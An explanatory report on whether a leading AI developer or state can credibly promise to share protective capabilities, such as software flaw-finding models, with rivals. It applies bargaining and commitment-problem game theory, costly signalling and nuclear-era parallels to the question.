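# Can a leading AI developer credibly promise to protect its rivals too?

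## What is being promised, and why a rival might doubt it

A company or state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) can offer to share the protection its systems provide with its competitors. For example, a developer whose model finds and repairs software flaws better than any competitor's could promise to protect them too. Anthropic, an American developer, did something close to this in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026), which let Google, Microsoft and others search for flaws with a model Anthropic had not released. A competitor that believes such an offer may spend less on its own defences and worry less about falling behind, so it may have little else to protect it if the offer fails.

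In this report, the leader is the company or state that is ahead, and the rival is the competitor to which it makes the promise. In the flaw-finding case, one firm makes a promise to another. States can also make such promises to each other, and a firm can make one to a foreign state, in which case two governments have a say in whether it is kept. The leader offers a protective capability, which is a system, or access to one, that reduces the harm an attack or accident would do to its holder. A flaw-finding model is one example, and a way to quickly design vaccines against an engineered virus would be another.

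### Three promises that sound alike

"We will protect you" can mean that the leader will hand over the technology. In the flaw-finding case, that would be the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the rival could then run on its own machines. It can also mean protection as a service, where the leader keeps control of the model and gives the rival access to it or its results. Or it can mean merely that the leader will not attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this last promise as one state might make it to others, and calls it restraint. Under it, the United States would choose not to threaten an adversary's survival even if its AI systems made that easy. A leader could keep this narrow promise and still spy on the rival, restrict its trade and leave every flaw in its software unrepaired.

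A leader can keep any one of these promises while breaking another. It might hand over its flaw-finding model on the agreed day and attack two years later, when it has a better model and knows what the old one misses. Or it might promise the model and supply only scans. Scans alone are useful, and some people want nothing more. Anthropic, for example, offers open-source projects free periodic scans by its strongest models (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). But a rival that expected the model's weights would still depend on the leader for every scan.

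A leader can also end a service without attacking anyone. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding software, from its Claude models, mainly because of reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was buying the company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to ..." Windsurf lost a coding tool rather than a defence, but a supplier or its government could revoke access to a defence in the same way.

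The reverse can happen too. A state could faithfully repair the software of another country's banks while its intelligence service kept a few flaws secret for its own use.

Leaders have a reason to provide protection as a service rather than hand over the technology, because most of it is dual use, here meaning that it can be used both to protect and to attack. A model that shows a company the weaknesses in its software can show an attacker the same weaknesses. Because of this worry, OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to a small number of approved customers in November 2026, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

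### Why make the offer, and why want it

Between states, the most dramatic motive for such a promise is to calm a frightened rival. A state that expects a competitor to become overwhelmingly strong may take preventive action, such as an attack or sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It argues that AI projects already invite the same treatment, since rivals could hack or bomb the data centres they depend on. Other analysts consider such attacks unlikely. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that China's leaders might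 be content to let the Americans develop artificial general intelligence first and then put it to better use, in which case attacking would only hurt them.

Mueller nevertheless includes "reassure and reward" among the ways to prevent an attack, alongside defence and threats of retaliation. The idea is to make peace more attractive to the rival, for example by sharing technology. But he notes that sharing may make a rival less hostile while increasing its ability to attack.

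The leader may also want to slow a race. In the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads both companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already visible among companies. Patell and Guest add that foreign governments that fear American AI might develop and deploy their own more recklessly to keep up. A rival that trusted the leader to protect it would have one less reason to hurry. But it would still want profit, prestige and independence, so the promise might slow the race only a little, even if the rival fully believed it.

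A leader may also protect its rivals because damage spreads. Competitors run much of the same software, and an intruder who gets into one company's systems can often reach its customers and suppliers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published in October 2026, describes two months of work with a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security firms to deal with critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Repairing PHP helps everyone who uses it, including competitors. This is probably the easiest motive for a rival to believe, because the leader is protecting itself, but it gives the leader no reason to repair software that only the rival uses. States have a similar interest in keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks the United States and China could share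 that interest, much as Washington and Moscow came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

None of these motives requires goodwill. A leader that planned to dominate its rivals later would also want them calm until then. Formal models of such promises make this problem precise.

One recent test suggests that even a rival with a good model of its own could benefit from another developer's help. The security company Echo set three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, to search the same three open-source projects by the same method, as Mitchell reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026). After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. Just one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. Echo sells security products, and some of the disagreement may be luck,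 since a model can find different things when someone runs it twice. Still, a developer that relied on its own model alone would probably have missed many flaws. A representative of a Chinese think tank also asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing, and the company refused on the spot, according to a New York Times report relayed in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. It is unclear whether the think tank wanted the model for defence, since it could also be used for attack.

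### What would make the promise believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep, because the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it, or be bound to, when it falls due. For example, a firm's promise to keep repairing a rival's servers is credible if the firm's own customers' data is stored on them. Patell and Guest note that game theorists apply a fairly strict standard, under which keeping the promise must be the rational choice when the time comes, however sincere the promiser was at the start. A leading AI developer may have to keep its promise long after making it, when it could be much stronger and run by different people.

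At the extreme, the leader might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others and stay ahead. A state that could disable every other country's nuclear weapons, and stop anyone from building more, would have one. Researchers disagree about whether AI could produce such an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it might do so through sensors that reveal submarines anywhere in the ocean, systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile shield that stops retaliation. Fearon doubts that any of this would be reliable enough to act on. A nuclear state can cut its command systems off from outside networks, scatter decoys, choose its moves at random, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance. The attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, with no chance to rehearse against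 the real opponent. Fearon argues his case better, because he works through the moves and countermoves while Hendrycks and colleagues mostly list possible weapons, but nobody can say with confidence what a far more capable AI system could do.

Fear of a decisive advantage can matter even if the advantage is impossible. Mueller stresses that governments act on what they believe, and a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent next year has the same reason to attack as one that is right. But uncertainty also helps the leader. Patell and Guest point out that a rival who is unsure whether the advantage will ever arrive, or whether the leader would abuse it, needs less reassurance than one who is certain of both. The leader may only need to keep the rival's fear below the point at which it would risk a war, and only until the rival catches up.

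Some of the reassurance could come from outside the leader's own incentives, through verification, which checks whether the leader is keeping its promise, and enforcement, which penalizes breaking the promise or makes breaking it impossible. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors checked compliance, and the enforcement was a rule that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A rival can easily have one without the other. For example, it would notice within a day if the leader stopped scanning its code, but might be unable to do anything about it.

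### Five questions for the rival

A rival that took the offer seriously would want answers to five questions.

1. Will the protection work? By October 2026 Anthropic's models had turned up more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software over six months, and the company had managed to review only about 6,000 of them by hand, Anthropic reported. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed and repaired it.
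2. Will the leader hand it over? Promises to share tend to fall due later, when the technology is ready or a crisis has begun. The leader may then deliver late, or deliver last year's version.
3. Will it stay on? In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, a notice of August 2026, the company said it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Cursor had been a customer for nearly four years. What changed was its owner: SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms.
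4. Can someone use it to attack? The leader will ask this about the rival. The rival should ask it about the leader too, because anyone who scans a company's private code learns where that company is weak.
5. Can a third party block it? In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Star relayed in *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). By June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The opposition was not final, but a company that needed the model in May had no say in the matter.

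Evidence about such promises, whether from a formal model, a laboratory experiment or a diplomatic archive, is useful to a rival to the extent that it helps answer one of these questions. A promise can have a good answer to one question and a terrible answer to another. For example, a shield that works perfectly but that the leader can switch off during a crisis may be worse for the rival than a mediocre one the rival owns.

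### The missile defence parallel

The closest historical parallel is missile defence, meaning systems that destroy ballistic missiles before they reach their targets. A working system would protect its owner's cities, but it would also let the owner launch a nuclear attack with less fear of retaliation. In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan wanted such a system for the United States and offered to share it with the Soviet Union, which did not accept.

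Reagan spoke for the government that would have owned the shield, whereas private firms build most of the leading AI systems. A firm cannot promise what its government will allow, and the government may find it hard to commit the firm. Foreign rivals may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Firms sometimes encourage that reading. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered protection to a long list of companies, it also declared that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the protection was not meant for China.

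The other difference is that people can copy software. A country that received a few interceptor missiles would still need factories, radars and trained crews before it had a shield, and the supplier could hold back spare parts. A country that received a model's weights could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and the leader could never take them back. That gives the rival the strongest possible assurance that the protection will stay on, but it is alarming for the leader, because whoever holds the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as Patell and Guest note. Selling access while keeping the weights avoids most of that risk, but a customer can still train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. One reason OpenAI gave for its decision on Cursor was that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's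 terms of service, and OpenAI linked to a news report that the breach was distillation.

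## What theory says about promises from a side that is growing stronger

An irreversible step, such as handing over a model's weights, can make a promise easier to believe. The economist Thomas Schelling described the principle in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He argued that people who bargain can gain by giving up some of their own freedom, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

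In one of Schelling's examples, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000, and the seller has no reason to believe him when he says that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His claim has become true, and the seller can check it. But Schelling notes that the seller can look up the third person and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet.

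Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued is what allows corporations to borrow money and sign contracts. An AI firm that promises to protect a rival firm can likewise agree to pay damages if it fails. A powerful state that makes the same promise to another state mostly cannot, because no court could force it to pay, so it has to look for substitutes. In another of Schelling's examples, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both of them.

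A kidnapper may want to free his victim, and the victim may sincerely want to promise silence, but both know that once free, the victim will have every reason to talk. Similarly, a leader that expects to become far stronger may mean its promise and still have no way to show that it will keep it.

### Why a growing lead can cause a fight that nobody wants

War destroys things, so some settlement should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and that rational states miss them for essentially two reasons. One is that each side has private information, such as how hard it would fight, and a reason to lie about it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in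 Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The other reason is harder to remedy, because even states that know everything about each other may still be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both would be better off agreeing to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the other to do so. Two traders might keep a similar agreement because they want each other's business next year. But a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, so the prospect of meeting again does not help. A rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage has the same difficulty, since it may never get a chance to punish a broken promise.

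The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), worked out how large a shift in power has to be before it causes a war. He considered two sides that divide a stream of benefits year after year. Either side can fight at any time for a chance of winning everything, but fighting destroys part of the total. The side that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less later than it could then take by force. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, meaning the total there is to divide minus what each side could expect from fighting. For states that care mostly about the long run, this happens when

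Δ(1 − d) > d

where d is the share of the total that war destroys and Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning.

Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of everything, and that the leader's chance of winning is about to jump from 50% to 90%. A war today would give each side half of the remaining 80% on average, or 40% of the original total. Both would be better off if they agreed to split everything 55 to 45 in the leader's favour forever. But by next year the leader could expect 72% from a war, so it would no longer settle for 55%, and the rival could hope for 28% at most. The rival therefore fights now for its 40%, even though neither side has misjudged the other. With these costs, any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the leader's chance of winning would have the same effect.

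Suddenness matters because if the leader's chances rose by only 2 points a year, the rival would do better each year to concede a little than to fight. It might end up just as weak, but without a war. Powell finds something similar when the two sides bargain over a source of strength, such as a mountain pass. Small gains lead to further small demands, and only a large jump in power leads to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. That conclusion is much stronger if the rival expects a sudden loss of power than if it expects a gradual decline.

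### A game with two kinds of leader

In these arguments, both sides know each other's motives. A real rival also has to guess whether the leader wants to dominate it at all. Patell and Guest add this doubt in a set of small three-stage games adapted from Fearon's and Powell's models. The games cover only the narrow promise of restraint, made by one state to another.

1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows which it is, while the rival knows only the odds. The leader then chooses a signal of size m, such as a public pledge that would cost it m to break.
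2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, each side loses c and the game ends.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero. If it exploits the advantage, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D from domination, minus the penalty m for breaking its pledge. A restrained leader gains nothing and pays the penalty.

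Patell and Guest solve the game by looking for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour and the rival's beliefs fit what it sees. In a pooling equilibrium, both kinds of leader send the same signal, so the rival learns nothing about which kind it faces. In a separating equilibrium, only the restrained leader sends the signal, so the rival can tell the two apart.

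A pooling equilibrium that keeps the peace exists only if m is at least as large as V_D. In that case even an aggressive leader would gain nothing by breaking its pledge, so the rival can safely leave the leader alone without knowing whether it is aggressive.

The basic game has no separating equilibrium. Suppose only restrained leaders made the pledge and the rival trusted everyone who made it. An aggressive leader would then make it too, because at worst it would decide to hold back and get zero, which is better than losing c in an early conflict.

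The pledge can separate the two kinds of leader in one special case, where an aggressive leader also loses something by holding back. For example, it may fear that the rival will build its own powerful AI and erase the advantage. Call this loss r. An aggressive leader will then refuse to make the pledge if r is at least c and the penalty m is at least V_D plus c. If V_D is 60 and c is 20, again as an illustration, separation requires a penalty of at least 80, whereas a penalty of 60 restrains both kinds of leader in the basic game. Separation also requires an aggressive leader that would rather fight a war today than leave its advantage unused, and few leaders are likely to be that extreme. When the pledge does expose one, it leads to the conflict it was meant to prevent, because the rival attacks any leader that refuses to make it.

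### Four ways to pay for a promise

The m in these games can stand for several kinds of cost, and the kind matters a great deal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs, which means spending something now, and tying hands, which means arranging to suffer later if one backs down. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that this omitted two kinds. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the signaller does afterwards, which makes four kinds in all.

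| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example for a leader promising restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now | No | A large gift to the rival |
| Installment | Later | No | The same gift in yearly parts that the leader cannot cancel |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would cost it allies if it broke it |
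| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | A deposit that it gets back for good conduct |

Fearon studied threats, which sunk costs can help make credible. A state that cares a great deal about a dispute gains more than a bluffer does when others believe its threat, so it will spend more to convince them. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. Real signals often have other effects. Mobilizing troops, for example, costs money but also improves the odds of winning, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* finds that bluffing is possible when a signal changes the balance of power in this way.

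An aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one when a rival believes its promise of restraint. In the illustration above, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid an early conflict, because it would lose 20 in one. An aggressive leader would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 60 from domination. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. And once a leader has paid, the money doesn't affect how it uses its advantage. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs alone cannot make restraint credible, though they suggest that voters may be angrier about a broken promise if it had also been expensive.

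Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader incurs them whatever it does. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base in a foreign country, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Quek also notes that some installments are optional, because the payer can stop. A promise to go on paying then needs something to support it, such as a penalty for stopping. The leader can likewise stop providing protection as a service, so a rival that receives a scan of its software every month has good evidence that the leader was willing to help last month, but much weaker evidence that it will help next year.

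Tied hands can work in principle because they change what the leader gains by breaking its word. But Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would ever be as large as the gain from dominating the world. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States came out ahead. Other countries usually punish bad faith in their later dealings with a state, but a state that no longer needs them may not care. Patell and Guest still think there would be some penalty, so a country that could simply outgrow its competitors would lose something by choosing to rule them as a tyrant.

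A promise between firms should be easier to support than one between states, because courts and customers can still punish a firm that breaks its word, and one firm usually gains less by ruining another than a state could by dominating the world. A firm's promise to a foreign state is probably the hardest to support this way. The firm could stake its own money and reputation, but its government might exploit the advantage instead, and the government would lose nothing when the firm's pledge failed.

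Reducible costs need a penalty just as large, and again they separate aggressive leaders from others only if an aggressive leader prefers early conflict to holding back. Their advantage is that the loss is concrete and does not depend on angry voters or on other countries keeping their influence. For this reason, Patell and Guest consider them among the more promising signals and explore escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets that the leader would forfeit if it broke its promise.

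### The power shift and type shift problems

Two further problems affect all four kinds of cost. Patell and Guest's power shift problem is that costs that bind the leader today may be too small to bind it once it is far stronger. A deposit of a tenth of a country's annual income is a large sum, but if AI made that country's economy grow tenfold, the same deposit would be only a hundredth of its income, and the country might willingly forfeit it to dominate everyone else. Evidence about the leader's character also loses value, because a state that respects its neighbours while they can hurt it has shown little about how it would treat them if they could not.

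The type shift problem is that the leader itself may change. Elections and successions bring in new people, and those already in power may come to want different things. Patell and Guest think a rival may assume that American aims will become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance, because nobody in government has ever held such power or shown that they would use it well.

They also give a formula for how much of this risk a rival will tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained leader has turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. The rival waits only if p is no more than c divided by V_B. If the rival would lose 20 in an early conflict (c) and 100 from being exploited (V_B), the limit is 20%. At that limit, even a rival that fully trusted today's American president would act early if it saw more than a 20% chance that the United States would turn on it later.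 A promise meant to last fifteen years would have to hold after that president left office.

The formula assumes that a newly aggressive leader would break the pledge, but such a leader would still keep it if the penalty were at least as large as the gain. The two problems are therefore worse together. A new government may value domination more than the old one did, while growth has made the penalty matter less to it. A pledge whose penalty was at first well above the gain from breaking it could then fail, even though neither change alone would have broken it.

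Patell and Guest suggest regular diplomacy as a partial remedy for changing intentions, since each meeting gives the rival newer evidence about what the leader wants. They admit that private assurances are very easy to give. Still, frequent contact could at least alert the leader if the rival is losing confidence, which it might otherwise learn too late.

### What delivered protection changes

A simple calculation shows how protection could help where promises fail. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that no pledge is strong enough to stop an aggressive leader. The rival loses 20 if it starts a conflict early and 100 if it waits and the leader exploits its advantage. The rival is sure that the leader will gain the advantage and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the leader is benign. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 100, or 50, which is more than 20, so it acts early.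 To get the rival to wait by winning its trust, the leader would have to convince it that this chance is at least 0.8.

Now suppose the rival sees only a 30% chance that the leader will gain the advantage. Its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15, so it waits, even though it trusts the leader no more than before.

In the final case, the rival is again certain that the leader will succeed, but the leader has already delivered protection that would cut the damage of exploitation from 100 to 35. The expected loss is now 0.5 × 35, or 17.5. The rival again waits without trusting the leader any more than before.

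A promise to deliver the same protection after the leader has gained its advantage would leave the expected loss at 50, because the rival would not need protection from a benign leader and an aggressive leader would not deliver it. Later protection could still help against terrorists or accidents, but not against the leader itself, which is the danger that makes the rival consider acting early.

For the same reason, an aggressive leader must not be able to take back the protection it has delivered. If the leader could switch it off, the loss would return to 100 in the very case the rival fears. The protection also has to keep working against the leader after the leader's technology has become much better, which may be difficult for a tool that finds software flaws.

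Schelling offers a way to arrange such a delivery between parties who distrust each other. Suppose two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second will want to cheat. But if they divide the money into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one small payment at a time. A leader and a rival could trade in the same way. For example, the leader could provide a little protection each time the rival became a little more open about its AI projects. This works only while each side still wants something from the other, so a leader that wanted the rival to believe its promise should finish delivering before the shift in power.

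### How far the assumptions hold

These models treat the leader and the rival as single rational actors, but governments contain factions. Powell shows how factions can cause a war that neither country as a whole would want. In his example, a governing faction must share the country's wealth with its opponents, and winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power. It may prefer a larger share of a war-damaged country to a smaller share of an undamaged one. The opposition would gladly buy the faction off, but cannot credibly promise to be generous once in office. Similarly, a rival's penalty that is large enough to deter the leading country as a whole may fail to deter the people who run it, because they might enjoy most of the gains from domination while the public bears most of the penalty.

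The calculation also leaves out the money a rival must keep spending on its defence while it waits. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war", even though he seems to have believed deterrence would work. Protection that is cheap to run would reduce this pressure, and an expensive service from the leader might add to it.

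The sizes of the losses are just as uncertain. If attacking the leader's data centres could escalate to nuclear war, the rival's loss from an attack might be far more than 20, and it might wait even when it expects the leader to be aggressive. The leader faces a related problem in choosing a penalty, which has to exceed what the rival believes an aggressive leader would gain. Even a leader that does not want to dominate anyone may therefore have to risk an enormous sum to reassure a frightened rival.

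Patell and Guest's games end once the leader has made its choice, as if its advantage lasted forever. If the rival could catch up, reputation would matter again, since the leader would one day have to deal with the countries it had betrayed. But a temporary advantage could also tempt an aggressive leader to hurry, because it would lose something by waiting. This is the loss r from the special case, and in that model it raises the penalty needed to deter an aggressive leader from V_D to V_D plus r. With a gain of 60 and a loss of 30 from waiting, the penalty must be 90 rather than 60.

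Patell and Guest's more general reply to pessimists is that a rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. The probabilities of each step multiply, so the 30% chance in the worked example could come from a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50% chance that this leader reaches it first. The rival need not believe that the leader is trustworthy, only that the whole chain of events is fairly unlikely.

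This seems right, but the rival's uncertainty may not last. Powell describes how Britain began the 1930s unsure of Hitler's ambitions and became more willing to fight as it learned more about them. In the worked example, a breakthrough that raised the leader's chance of gaining the advantage from 30% to just over 40% would make an unprotected rival act early. A rival that already had the protection would still wait even if that chance rose to 100%.

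## What theory says about sharing the protection itself

Protection already delivered can keep a frightened rival from acting early, but the leader needs a reason to deliver it. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022) named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, suggests one. The lagging state gives up one line of research, and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. No court enforces the deal, but each side keeps it because breaking it would restart a race.

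Even a deal that both sides keep could leave them in more danger. In the 1980s, analysts of missile defence found that if both sides had shields, each could have a reason to attack first, and some of their reasoning applies to AI.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager model two states that build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Eventually one discovery is transformative AI, a breakthrough that decides the race, but neither state knows in advance when it will come. Each round has four steps.

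1. Each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, the race is over. From then on the winner gains something in every round and the loser loses something.
4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead chooses how much of its knowledge to share.

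Ordinary discoveries are valuable too, especially to a state that has them to itself. A discovery worth 1 per round to a leader that keeps it secret is worth only a half to each state once both have it, so the leader always loses something by sharing.

Under the deal, the rival does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the rival does research, both go back to acting as they would have without a deal, which usually means racing. The leader is guaranteed to finish first and avoids the accidents its rival would have caused. The rival gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, and spends nothing on research.

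The leader keeps the last discovery, transformative AI itself, and neither state makes any further choices after that. The deal could therefore provide protection before a shift in power, but it gives no reason to expect the leader to keep protecting anyone afterwards. Stafford and Trager also leave out sabotage and war, which the rival threatened in Patell and Guest's games.

### Why a payment can fail where knowledge works

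The leader could pay the rival to stay out of the race. But if it paid the full amount upfront, the rival could take the money and race anyway.

Regular payments have a less obvious problem. Suppose the rival would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind. At that point the leader would stop paying, because it would have nothing left to prevent. A rival four discoveries behind can see this coming, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, and sees little point in paying a rival that is three behind. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the start, so the rival never accepts the deal.

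Sharing knowledge avoids this because the rival never falls further behind. After ten years the rival is still as able to resume the race as it was on the first day, so the leader still has a reason to share.

Stafford and Trager find cases in which both payments and knowledge sharing work, and others in which only payments do. Sharing knowledge works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. The rival can then predict fairly well when the payments would stop, whereas a deal to share knowledge would last a long time.

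In a footnote, they mention that the leader might also compensate its rival by letting it use the technology without learning how it works, for example through an online interface. Protection as a service fits this description, and it probably has the same weakness as a payment. A rival that receives monthly scans of its software gets safer software but doesn't learn to build a better scanner. As the leader pulls ahead, it has less to lose by ending the service.

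### Neither too close nor too far

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each new discovery by the leader has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. If only the leader does research, the race lasts 25 rounds on average. Winning gives a payoff of 1 per round afterwards, and losing gives a payoff of −4.

With these numbers, the deal works only if the rival is exactly two discoveries behind. A rival that is one behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the rival is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, because the leader will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

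Surprisingly, higher stakes make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap between leader and rival. A rival only one discovery behind would now accept it, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind will drop out on its own, or the leader will share with it just to avoid accidents. If they are very valuable, both states will race regardless of the gap between them, because neither will give up the profits.

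The middle range could be hard to stay in. The deal keeps the gap constant in the model, but in practice a rival might fall behind for other reasons, such as losing access to advanced chips. The leader would then have less reason to share just as the rival's need grew. Sharing too much is also risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the rival is not very capable, the rival holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so sharing enough to help it catch up could remove that restraint.

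Firms may need less of a threat to make them share. Chen and Zeng (2026) show in *Voluntary Technology Sharing to Rivals* that a firm can profit from giving a competitor the technology for a new product. The new product takes some sales from the competitor's existing one, so the competitor may price less aggressively, which helps the firm that shared. A defensive tool that nobody sells would not have this effect on prices.

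### What each side can hide

The rival might secretly keep doing research while it accepts the leader's technology. Stafford and Trager test this by assuming that the leader cannot see the research. The rival must then leave its discoveries unused, because using them widely would reveal the research. An accident would reveal it too. In some cases the rival still gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. In others the rival is better off honest, for example if transformative AI is likely to take a long time or accidents would do great damage. Cheating would then mean spending money and risking its free supply of the leader's technology for a small chance of winning.

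The leader can also cheat by hiding its discoveries. If the rival cannot see them, the two can instead agree that the leader will hand over one piece of technology every so many rounds. The rival then only has to check whether it arrives. But a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing new to hand over. The rival cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal can collapse even when both sides are honest.

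This helps with late or missing deliveries more than with poor ones. In the model, all discoveries are equally valuable and the rival knows what it has received. A real rival would have to work out whether the flaw-finding AI system it received was the leader's second best or its tenth best.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected that this would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers could not ignore them. The final text promised "the fullest possible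 exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

About 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them. It is unclear how much of this is due to shared technology. Alliances and security guarantees also helped. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States never committed itself to helping countries that gave up the bomb. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

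The treaty is weaker evidence that such a bargain could work between the two strongest competitors. The superpowers made this deal with countries well behind them and kept their own weapons. Neither stopped its own programme in return for the other's technology.

### When equal shields reward the first strike

If a leader shares its protection and both sides end up with the same shield, they might still be less safe than before. This is because they could lose first-strike stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis.

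Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, 800 on land and 200 on submarines that the other side cannot find. Without shields, a surprise attack might destroy all the land warheads, but the victim could still fire the other 200 at the attacker's cities, so neither side would want to start that war.

Now suppose each side has a shield that can stop 250 warheads. One side fires all 1,000 of its warheads. The victim's shield stops 250, and the other 750 destroy all of the victim's 800 warheads on land, which is possible because some missiles carry several warheads each. The victim fires its remaining 200, and the attacker's shield stops them all. The attacker has disarmed its opponent without losing a city. If it had waited, the same thing might have happened to it, so even a peaceful government would be afraid to wait in a crisis.

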